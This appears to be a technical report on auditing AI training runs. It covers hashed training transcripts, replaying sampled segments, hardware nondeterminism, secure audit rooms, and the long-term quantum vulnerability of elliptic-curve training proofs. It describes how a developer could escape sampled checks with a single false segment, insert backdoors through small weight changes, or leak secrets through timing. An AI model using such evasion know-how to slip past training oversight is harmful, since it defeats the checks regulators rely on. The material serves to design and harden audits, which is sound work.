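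In July 2026, a lattice-based signature scheme called HAWK turned out to be much weaker than its designers had thought. It was a candidate for a US standard and had withstood two years of expert review, but nobody had deployed it. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the scheme's key strength. If that strength is counted in bits, an attack that should take 2¹²⁸ steps takes about 2⁶⁴. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

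HAWK's security rests on the *lattice isomorphism problem*, not on SIS with a random matrix. Its public key is a disguised description of the ordinary grid of whole-number points, and an attacker who finds out how the description corresponds to the grid has the signing key. The lattice behind an Ajtai commitment comes from a random matrix and has no such hidden simple form. The attack doesn't break Module-SIS, ML-DSA or any of the proof systems above.

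Two years of review looks like weak evidence of security, which is a problem for Grand Danois. It relies on *vanishing-SIS*, a variant from about 2023 in which the entries in each row of the matrix are products of a few random numbers instead of independent random numbers. Module-SIS has been studied much more, but mostly by people, and serious searches for attacks by AI models have become cheap only recently. If these searches keep failing, that will be a good reason to trust Module-SIS more.

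If Module-SIS were partially broken, as HAWK was, designers could easily protect new proofs by using larger matrices. But proofs that a developer had already handed over would still have commitments of the old size, and a 128-bit proof from 2027 might be forgeable in 2⁶⁴ steps.

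## Hashed training transcripts and spot-check re-execution

An auditor can check a training run without a succinct proof, by redoing parts of it. The developer publishes hashes of its records while it trains, and the auditor later picks random stretches of the run, recomputes them and compares the results. This takes far less computation than proving the same stretches, and quantum computers hardly threaten it. However, the auditor needs the real weights and data, and everyone else has to trust the auditor's report.

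### The training transcript

The method began as *proof of learning*, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 so that developers could prove a model was theirs. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted it to check whether a developer has followed rules about training. The developer keeps a *training transcript*, which contains the settings (including the code and the random seed), the training data in the order used, and *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved at intervals. The auditor at first gets only hashes of these. To check the segment between two checkpoints, she retrains from the earlier one on the recorded data and tests whether the result is close to the later one.

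A checkpoint must include the optimiser's running averages of past gradients as well as the weights, because the next update depends on both. With Adam, a common optimiser, these averages take twice as much space as the weights. For Llama 3.1 405B stored as 32-bit numbers, one checkpoint takes about 4.9 terabytes and 100 checkpoints take about 490 terabytes.

The developer should hash the settings and data before training starts, and each checkpoint as soon as it exists. Otherwise it could do a forbidden run first and write a harmless transcript afterwards. Attackers managed to forge transcripts for the earliest checkpoint-replay schemes, so later designs leave the developer fewer choices. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, calculate the random seed from the data:

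s = H( H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r ),

where d₁ to dₐ are the data items and r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks, so that it can try several runs on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer changes one letter in one document, both come out completely different, so it can't adjust the data later to fit a finished model. The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist before training.

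### Why an honest rerun gives different bits

Two GPU models can run the same training step on the same data and produce different weights. Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions, and GPUs with different numbers of cores split their sums differently.

Chips also differ in when they round. Suppose two chips keep three significant digits and calculate 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. A chip that rounds the product first gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01, while one that rounds only at the end gets 0.0088. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further differences: Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, and different makes of chip generate different random numbers from the same seed. Standard software has a "deterministic" mode, but it only makes repeated runs on the same machine match.

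These differences are tiny at first, but any difference changes the hash completely. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that a hash mismatch proves nothing as long as training isn't reproducible.

### Tolerances, recorded rounding and fixed order

The simplest response is to accept a near match. Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the two results by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved by 10 and the rerun ends 0.1 away from the developer's checkpoint, the error is 1%. The segments have to be short because the differences grow with every step. According to *SciCheck* (2026), a few steps from a committed starting point can be reproduced apart from this noise. *OVIG* (2026) applies a tolerance to gradients instead, on the grounds that exact replay is hard to use in optimised training.

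A tolerance places almost no burden on the developer, but it lets through any cheating smaller than the noise. Choi and colleagues warn that small changes to the weights could be enough to insert a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes how an auditor can match the developer's results exactly by using a record of how the developer rounded. The developer calculates with more digits than it needs and rounds after each layer. Two GPUs usually round to the same number, but if one gets 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The developer therefore records which way it rounded such borderline values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

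Tests on three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights every time. For GPT-2, a small language model, the records took about 20 megabytes per step, although the auditor needed only about 20 of the recorded decisions. The extra digits are a bigger drawback, because large models normally train in 16-bit formats for speed.

The other approach is to make every chip add numbers in the same order. The company Gensyn does this with a software library called RepOps. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports the first tests, in which training a one-billion-parameter Llama model took 67% longer on an A100 GPU and 374% longer on an older T4. That version worked only on single GPUs.

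Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, then used RepOps on 48 H100 GPUs to train Open-1B, a 1.6-billion-parameter language model, on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can redo a step of this run on a single GPU, a CPU or an Apple computer and get exactly the same bits. The data and weights are public, so the audit doesn't need to hide them.

| Method | Test | Developer's training time | Where the bits match |
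|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance (Choi and colleagues) | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Almost unchanged | Only approximate matches |
| Recorded rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 1.2–1.4 times as long | Three NVIDIA GPU types |
| RepOps (Arun and colleagues) | Llama, 1 billion parameters, one A100 | 1.7 times as long | Different GPU types |
| RepOps (Donaghy and colleagues) | Open-1B, 48 H100s | About 5 times as long | GPUs, ordinary processors and Apple chips |
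| Fixed order on one GPU type (Peigné and colleagues) | 7 billion parameters, eight GPUs | 1.02–1.08 times as long | The same GPU type |

The factor of five excludes hashing, which took another 6 seconds per step. With hashing, Open-1B trained at 169,000 tokens per second, compared with 1.14 million for ordinary software on the same machines, a total slowdown of 6.7 times. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the hashing time by hashing on the GPUs.

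Most of this slowdown comes from making different kinds of chip produce the same results. An auditor with the same GPU model as the developer doesn't need that, and the last row suggests she could get exact matches with a slowdown of a few per cent. But she would need access to those GPUs, which may be difficult if the developer designs its own chips.

For inference, the slowdown may be avoidable altogether. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that an auditor can reproduce a model's outputs exactly if the developer records details such as the GPU model, the exact weights and how the work was divided between chips. The software must also not let parallel threads add to the same number in whatever order they finish. Nobody seems to have shown the same for large training runs, which also need a backward pass.

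### How many segments to check

The formula for sampled entries also applies to segments: if a fraction f of them is false and the auditor redoes k, the developer escapes with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. This assumes that redoing a false segment always exposes it. For a run with a million segments, the chances of escaping are:

| False segments | 100 checks | 1,000 checks | 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
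| 100,000 | 0.003% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

Open-1B took 80,957 steps. If 1% of them were false, checking 459 steps at random would find at least one false step with 99% probability. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues report, one H100 could redo 459 steps in about five days if the auditor has a checkpoint for each one. With checkpoints only every 100 steps, she would first have to redo about 50 steps on average to reach each selected step.

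Sampling is unlikely to catch a single false segment unless the auditor redoes most of the run. Her chance of finding it equals the share of segments she redoes, so she has to redo 950,000 segments out of a million to catch one false segment with 95% probability. The attack described earlier, switching to a different model, requires only one false segment, however much secret training that model has had. So f can be one in a million even if most of the computation is undeclared.

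### Cheaper tests for the whole run

Choi and colleagues therefore add tests that take little computation and cover every segment. One checks for sudden jumps in the weights, as Baker and colleagues also suggest. Another relies on a language model predicting text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. In Choi and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2, this advantage was largest at the next checkpoint and then faded. If a developer switches models partway through, the new model lacks this advantage on the data from before the switch.

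The auditor can test this with 1% of the data, so the tests take about 1.3% of the training compute. The tests also show whether the developer skipped much of the declared data, but they can't detect extra data, because the auditor can't test text she doesn't know about. Re-running the segment does detect extra data. In one experiment, adding 5% computer code to a segment moved the weights noticeably further from the honest result than the usual noise does.

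All of these tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. Donaghy and colleagues cite research showing that a few examples can be enough to insert a backdoor. Their answer is to have many volunteers redo different steps until they have covered the whole run. That may work for a public model with 1.6 billion parameters, but a secret frontier model can't have thousands of volunteer auditors.

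Shavit's protocol also checks the chips. Their firmware copies part of the weights from memory at random moments, about once every ten days per chip in his example, and stores a hash. When inspectors examine a chip, the developer has to produce a transcript that matches the hash. A secret run leaves hashes that match no declared transcript, and runs that use more computation leave more of them. If a developer owns 100,000 H100s and the limit is 10²⁵ operations, inspecting about 770 chips a year would catch a run twice the limit with 90% probability. This works only if the developer can't tamper with the firmware unnoticed and inspectors know about all the chips.

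### When the results don't match

If the auditor's result differs from the developer's, they need a way to find out who is right. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, the auditor repeats the whole training and builds her own Merkle tree of checkpoints. The two sides then compare hashes from the root down. With a million checkpoints, they need about 20 comparisons to find the first checkpoint that differs, and a judge only has to redo the training between that checkpoint and the previous one.

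Arun and colleagues narrow the dispute further, to a single operation such as one matrix product. In their system, Verde, a customer hires several companies to train the same model, and a *referee* with little computing power settles any disagreement. The customer gets the right result if at least one company is honest, but if they all cheat, Verde accepts one of the false results.

Repeating a $100 million training run to check it would cost roughly another $100 million, so an auditor of frontier models has to rely on samples. When a sample doesn't match, the dispute procedure can show which side got an operation wrong, but not whether the cause was cheating or a faulty chip.

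### Secure rooms

The developer won't want to give an auditor its weights and data. Shavit suggests re-running the segments on a cluster of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The developer loads the real data, and the cluster checks it against the published hashes, re-runs the segments, and outputs only "passed" or "failed".

Rival states are unlikely to trust the same computer. In its 2026 draft, MIRI therefore proposes an isolated room in the developer's data centre with at least three independently built systems, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Optical splitters give them identical inputs, and no result leaves the room unless all the systems produce the same one. Exact reproducibility matters here too, because otherwise untampered systems would produce different results.

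Each side's system can use fast GPUs that it doesn't fully trust. A small, simple device gives a GPU the inputs but not the developer's claimed result, then compares that result with the GPU's output. A tampered GPU can't simply return the claimed result because the device never sends it.

The verifier's machine has access to the developer's secrets, so its output could leak them. The developer's equipment receives and resends each message because the machine could otherwise hide data in the exact timing. The machine could also leak one bit with each deliberate failure, so the two sides have to agree on how many failures are acceptable.

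The draft works out these checks mainly for inference, and re-executing training would take more equipment. The room might hold as few as three server racks, but the optimiser averages and weights of Llama 3.1 405B alone would fill the memory of 61 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Chips that sign a record of what they ran could be an alternative to the room, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a substantial, though narrowing, gap between today's commercial versions and ones that could withstand attacks by a state with physical access to them.

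### Cost and trust compared with succinct proofs

Kaizen takes 22 minutes to prove one training step of the image network, while Srivastava and colleagues needed 6 seconds per step for the same network, or 220 times less. The gap is far larger for frontier models. With the figures used earlier for Llama 3.1 405B, redoing one of 100,000 training steps checks every multiplication in that step, takes about 260 GPU-hours and costs about $530. The sampled proof by Peigné and colleagues would cost about $14,000 and check only some of the entries in one of the step's 76,000 microbatches.

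Redoing 459 steps would cost about $240,000, or about $720,000 if three systems each repeat the work. It would take five days on 1,024 GPUs or 70 days on a single 72-GPU rack.

The commitments need only a collision-resistant hash function. Srivastava and colleagues use SHA-256, as do Arun and colleagues. A quantum computer could in principle find a SHA-256 collision in about 2⁸⁵ steps, but a cheater would have to find it before publishing the hash. A cheater who gets a quantum computer only afterwards has to match an existing hash, which takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. The auditor also picks the segments herself after the developer has published its hashes, so a cheater has no hash-generated challenges to retry offline. Signatures are more vulnerable. If the chips in Shavit's protocol sign their hashes with elliptic-curve keys, a quantum attacker could forge records later, unless the auditor collected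 the originals at the time.

A succinct proof convinces anyone who checks it, and if it is zero-knowledge, it also keeps the developer's secrets hidden. If a re-execution matches the transcript, the result convinces only people who trust the auditor or the secure room. If it doesn't match, a judge can confirm the mismatch by redoing the disputed operation, but only if the developer lets the judge see the data. A later auditor can repeat the check only if the developer still has the transcript and someone can still reproduce the original chips' arithmetic.

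## How long proofs about training must resist forgery

A forged proof does harm only if someone still relies on the claim when forgery becomes possible. The case against elliptic-curve proofs therefore has four premises:

1. The claim still matters in some later year.
2. By then, someone has a quantum computer that can calculate discrete logarithms on the curve.
3. Someone who gains from a false claim can use that computer or get hold of its results.
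4. The auditor still accepts elliptic-curve proofs that nobody recorded before the computer existed.

If all four hold, the proof stops being evidence in that year. Each is open to objection, and the auditor largely controls the last one.

### How long a claim matters

Many claims about training go out of date quickly. A developer may retire a model after two years, and a run that looked alarmingly large in 2027 may look small in 2032.

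The law often requires records for longer than that. The EU AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems keep technical documentation for ten years after the system enters the market. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets the same period for general-purpose models, whose documentation includes the amount of computation used in training. A compute figure for a model released in 2027 would have to remain available until 2037. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software, let injured people sue for ten years, or 25 if the injury is slow to appear.

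Treaty declarations could matter for even longer, because model weights don't degrade with age. If a developer keeps training an old model, the total computation behind the new one includes the original run. An auditor who checks that total in 2047 may have to rely on a proof from 2027.

### Mosca's inequality

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for when to replace a vulnerable system. There is a problem if

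x + y > z,

where x is the number of years the protection has to last, y is the number of years until people stop using the old system, and z is the number of years until a capable quantum computer exists.

Suppose it is the end of 2026 and a regulator will accept pairing-based proofs for another two years. If a filing has to stay believable for three years, the last proof has to hold until the end of 2031, so x + y is 5. For a treaty declaration that matters for twenty years, the last proof has to hold until the end of 2048, so x + y is 22. If a quantum computer arrives at the end of 2034, z is 8 and only the filings are safe. If it arrives at the end of 2029, neither is safe.

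Mosca's test was designed for secrets and can be too strict for proofs. An attacker who has already copied an encrypted file may be able to decrypt it once a quantum computer is available. But if an auditor records that a proof existed before the quantum computer did, the proof can't have been forged with that computer.

### The falling estimates

A quantum computer's *physical qubits* make errors far too often for such a long calculation, so designers combine many of them into each much more reliable *logical qubit*. According to *IonQ Compiles Shor’s Attack on secp256k1 Down to 19,397 Ions* (2026), a team estimated in 2017 that attacking a 256-bit curve would take 2,330 logical qubits and about 130 billion Toffoli gates. In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues at Google reduced the estimate to either 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates or 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million gates. At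 15 microseconds per gate, these versions would take 18 and 23 minutes respectively.

Google kept its circuits secret, but Schrottenloher (2026) published similar ones in June in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. Two companies have since estimated what the attack would take on their own kinds of hardware. *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* (Häner, Tripier and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine for IonQ, which builds trapped-ion computers. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) does the same for Alice & Bob, which builds superconducting circuits called cat qubits. All three physical estimates are for secp256k1, the curve Bitcoin uses.

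| Estimate | Hardware | Physical qubits | Time per attempt | Assumed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, March | Superconducting | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| Häner and colleagues, September | Trapped ions | 19,397 | 25.7 days | 1 in 10,000 for two-qubit gates |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October | Cat qubits | 29,588 | About an hour | 1 in 2,000 for phase flips, none for bit flips |

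The smaller machines depend on better hardware. Google's estimate assumes error rates the company has already achieved on small chips, with each qubit connected to four neighbours. The main problem is building half a million such qubits.

IonQ's error rate comes from an experiment with two ions, but the design needs that rate across more than 19,000 ions for almost a month. By the design's own cautious formula, memory errors would spoil 23% of attempts at 1 error per 10,000 gates and 89% at 1.5. Even if everything works as planned, an attempt has an estimated 63% chance of success, or 41% by the bound that Häner and colleagues can prove. An attacker would therefore need 41 to 63 days on average.

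A qubit can suffer two kinds of error, bit flips and phase flips. Cat qubits suppress bit flips, so most of the error correction can deal with phase flips alone. Pappalardo and colleagues assume no bit flips, which in practice means about one per qubit per century. They describe a much smaller test problem for which one every two months would be acceptable, but even that is far beyond anything measured so far. They worked out the full hardware schedule only for an attack on RSA, another widely used cryptosystem, and reused its parts for the elliptic-curve estimate.

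The circuits are still improving. *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) discusses an 893-qubit version of the attack's main building block. In late November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) showed how to split the attack into 102 separate runs, each with 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million gates. This greatly increases the total work, but the computer only has to avoid errors for the length of one run.

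### Machines that exist

No existing quantum computer comes close, as IonQ acknowledges in *We Just Published the First Full-Stack Blueprint for Breaking 256-Bit Elliptic-Curve Signatures*. IonQ's current commercial computers have about 100 qubits. The largest array of qubits so far has about 6,000, according to a Starknet post described in EconoTimes' *Starknet Cites 26-Fold Drop in Estimated Qubits Needed to Break Wallet Key* (2026), but an array isn't yet a computer that can run a long, error-corrected calculation. As of April, the largest number anyone had factored by running Shor's algorithm on a quantum device was still 15, according to *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computing with Trapped Ions* (2026).

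IonQ plans to have 10,000 physical qubits in 2027 and 20,000 in 2028. Its chief executive, Niccolo de Masi, expects quantum computers to break today's cryptography before 2030. IonQ also sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in predicting early dates. In its roadmap, IonQ promises logical error rates below 10⁻⁷, while the memory in the attack design needs an error rate of about 10⁻¹¹ per cycle.

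Independent experts have been more cautious. In a 2024 survey for the Global Risk Institute, 32 experts gave an average chance of 19–34% that by 2034 a quantum computer could break a 2,048-bit RSA key within a day. They answered before this year's estimates came out. Elliptic curves are also easier to break than RSA, since the cat-qubit design would take an hour for secp256k1 and three days for RSA-2048.

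Waiting for a clear warning would be risky. Babbush and colleagues expect progress to come in jumps, as engineers overcome one scaling problem after another. Once a machine can break a 32-bit curve, a 256-bit curve may follow soon, and whoever builds the first such machine may not announce it.

An attacker might not need a quantum computer. In October 2026, AI systems disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, rank this among the year's biggest shocks in theoretical computer science. A paper by Liu, Zhang and Ren builds on that work to give an algorithm that computes elliptic-curve discrete logarithms on ordinary computers in less than exponential time. Kanno (2026), in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, worked through the algorithm for a standard 256-bit curve, where one step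 alone would take far more work than the best older attack. For now, there is no reason to lower the security estimates for curves of this size.

### From Bitcoin's curve to BN254 and BLS12-381

The prime for Bitcoin's curve, 2²⁵⁶ − 2³² − 977, allows arithmetic shortcuts that don't work for the primes behind BN254 and BLS12-381, the curves that pairing-based proofs use instead. Schrottenloher also gives a circuit that works for any 256-bit prime but needs 84 million gates instead of 58 million. The larger count is a reasonable estimate for BN254.

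BLS12-381 has 381-bit coordinates, but the secret number is still about 255 bits long. The attack therefore needs about as many point additions as before, but each one works on longer numbers. The number of gates for multiplication grows with the square of the length, so each addition takes a bit more than twice as many gates. The number of logical qubits grows by about half. *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar increase with a different circuit, from 1,333 qubits at 256 bits to 1,973 at 384.

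These gate counts give rough times for one attempt:

| Curve | Toffoli gates | Logical qubits | At Google's speed | IonQ's estimate, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| secp256k1 | 58 million | About 1,450 | 14 minutes | 26 days |
| BN254 | 84 million | About 1,450 | 21 minutes | 37 days |
| BLS12-381 | About 180 million | About 2,200 | 45 minutes | 80 days |

The first row at Google's speed is slightly faster than Google's estimate because Schrottenloher's circuit has fewer gates. IonQ's circuit for secp256k1 takes only about 40 million gates, so the last column scales IonQ's 26 days up in proportion to the gate counts. The column also assumes that the machine has enough qubits and good enough error correction for the longer calculation. Switching from BN254 to BLS12-381 would therefore add very little time.

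The setup behind a KZG or Groth16 proof stays the same for years, and calculating its secret number τ once is enough to forge proofs under it. A machine that takes weeks to do this is therefore still useful to a forger, though it would be too slow to steal bitcoin in transit, which requires breaking a key in about ten minutes. The forger can also check each result, since only the right τ turns G into the published point τG, and loses only time if an attempt fails.

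An attacker who isn't in a hurry can also use a less reliable machine. At IonQ's speed of about 40 million gates in 26 days, the 102 runs that Guang and colleagues describe would take a little over two years, or less if several machines shared them. Their figures are for the curve secp256k1, and part of the saving comes from six symmetries of that curve. BN254 and BLS12-381 have equations of the same form and the same kind of symmetries, so much of the method should also work on them.

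### Who would forge a training proof?

Even a slow quantum computer would take only a few months to recover a setup secret, and its owner could then use it for other work. This matters because the first quantum computers will be rare, and their owners might prefer other uses, such as a government reading a rival's messages or a criminal stealing bitcoin.

The risk of forgery by an ordinary company is still small. To hide an oversized run from its regulator in 2030, a developer would probably have to get the setup secret from a government. It would also have to keep employees quiet and explain its electricity bills. These obstacles are a better reason to trust a three-year filing than any forecast about quantum hardware.

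A treaty is different because the governments that might cheat are also likely to own the first quantum computers able to forge pairing-based proofs. They would also have good reason to keep such a machine secret. Using it to forge a proof would not reveal it, as stealing bitcoin might, because a forged proof looks just like a genuine one.

### When the auditor first sees the proof

A Groth16 proof from 2027 is still good evidence in 2045 if the auditor has had a copy all along, but not if she first sees it in 2045. The second case could easily arise. A developer might keep a proof in case of a lawsuit, or a country might join a treaty twenty years after the others and ask to see the original evidence.

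Mosca's test becomes much easier to pass if there is a reliable record of when each proof was made. The developer then only has to make and record the proof before the quantum computer exists, so the condition for trouble changes from x + y > z to y > z. For the treaty declaration, this reduces the critical period from 22 years to two. The twenty-year lifetime matters only for proofs that weren't recorded in time.

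### Timestamps that a quantum computer can't forge

Many timestamping services sign a document's hash together with the current time, but a quantum attacker could forge backdated signatures for any service that uses an elliptic-curve or RSA key.

A service can avoid this by relying on hashes. Each day, it puts everything it has received into a Merkle tree and publishes the root in places that nobody can change, such as newspapers and the archives of rival governments. For a million proofs, each developer has to keep a path of only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The service could also put the root in a Bitcoin block. Quantum computers threaten Bitcoin's signatures, but Babbush and colleagues conclude that they don't threaten *proof of work*, the hash calculations that make old blocks hard to replace.

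The record should cover the proof, the statement, the setup parameters and the exact version of the verifier. If the statement is confidential, the developer can add a salt before hashing and reveal everything later. If the hash function starts to look weak, the service can rehash the old records with a stronger one, as long as it does so before anyone can find collisions.

Even if a proof is timestamped, a developer with a quantum computer could later pass off a different model as the one in the proof if the proof identifies the model only by a Pedersen commitment. To prevent this, the statement should include a Merkle root of the weights, and the proof should show that the root is correct.

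The timestamp must also be older than the first capable quantum computer, including any secret one. An auditor should therefore set the cut-off date for timestamps well before she expects such a machine, rather than wait for a public demonstration. Timestamping costs almost nothing, so developers have no good reason to put it off.

### Proving the claim again

A developer can replace an old elliptic-curve proof with a hash-based one if it kept its training transcript and published hash commitments to it at the time of the run.

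Storage is affordable. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, keeping 100 checkpoints (490 terabytes) for twenty years would cost around $590,000 at $5 per terabyte per month. But if the run has 100,000 steps, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the developer must redo about 500 steps on average to reach a randomly chosen one, which costs about $265,000 at today's prices. Keeping 1,000 checkpoints would cut that cost to a tenth but make storage ten times as expensive.

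The new audit can also pick different steps from the first, so it may catch something the first one missed. But the transcript has to survive. A developer may go bankrupt or delete its records, and in 2045 someone still has to be able to reproduce the rounding of a 2027 GPU. A dishonest developer would benefit from losing the records. If the auditor treats missing records as a failed audit, she will sometimes punish honest developers, but if she excuses missing records, cheating becomes easy. Re-proving therefore works better as a backup for timestamps than as a replacement.

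### Official deadlines

Governments already have timetables for replacing vulnerable cryptography. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a US executive order of 22 June 2026 sets deadlines for important federal systems four to five years earlier than the previous target of 2035. The dates take effect through guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, according to Cybersecurity Dive. *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026) explains that the order also sets deadlines for some government contractors. The other dates below come from guidance issued in 2024 and 2025.

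| Authority | Deadlines |
|---|---|
| US executive order (2026) | Key establishment by the end of 2030, digital signatures by the end of 2031 |
| NIST, the US standards agency (2024 draft) | No elliptic-curve signatures or key exchange after 2035 |
| NSA, for US national security systems | New purchases from January 2027, mandatory use by the end of 2031, full transition by 2035 |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre (2025) | Planning by 2028, the most important systems by 2031, everything by 2035 |
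| EU roadmap (2025) | First steps by the end of 2026, high-risk uses by the end of 2030, as much of the rest as feasible by the end of 2035 |

These deadlines cover encryption and signatures but don't mention succinct proofs. The US order gives agencies an extra year for signatures, which makes sense when someone checks a signature immediately, because an attacker can't forge it until the quantum computer exists. A training proof that someone first reads in 2045 must resist forgery for much longer.

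An auditor therefore has to set her own deadline. She could, for example, refuse new elliptic-curve proofs from the end of 2028, when IonQ hopes to have 20,000 qubits, and accept older ones only with a timestamp from before that date. This would leave developers two years to switch to hash-based proofs. Hash-based provers already exist for small models, but nobody has released an open-source one that can handle a whole large language model. If none exists by the deadline, developers could still give the auditor hashed transcripts and let her re-run parts of the training.
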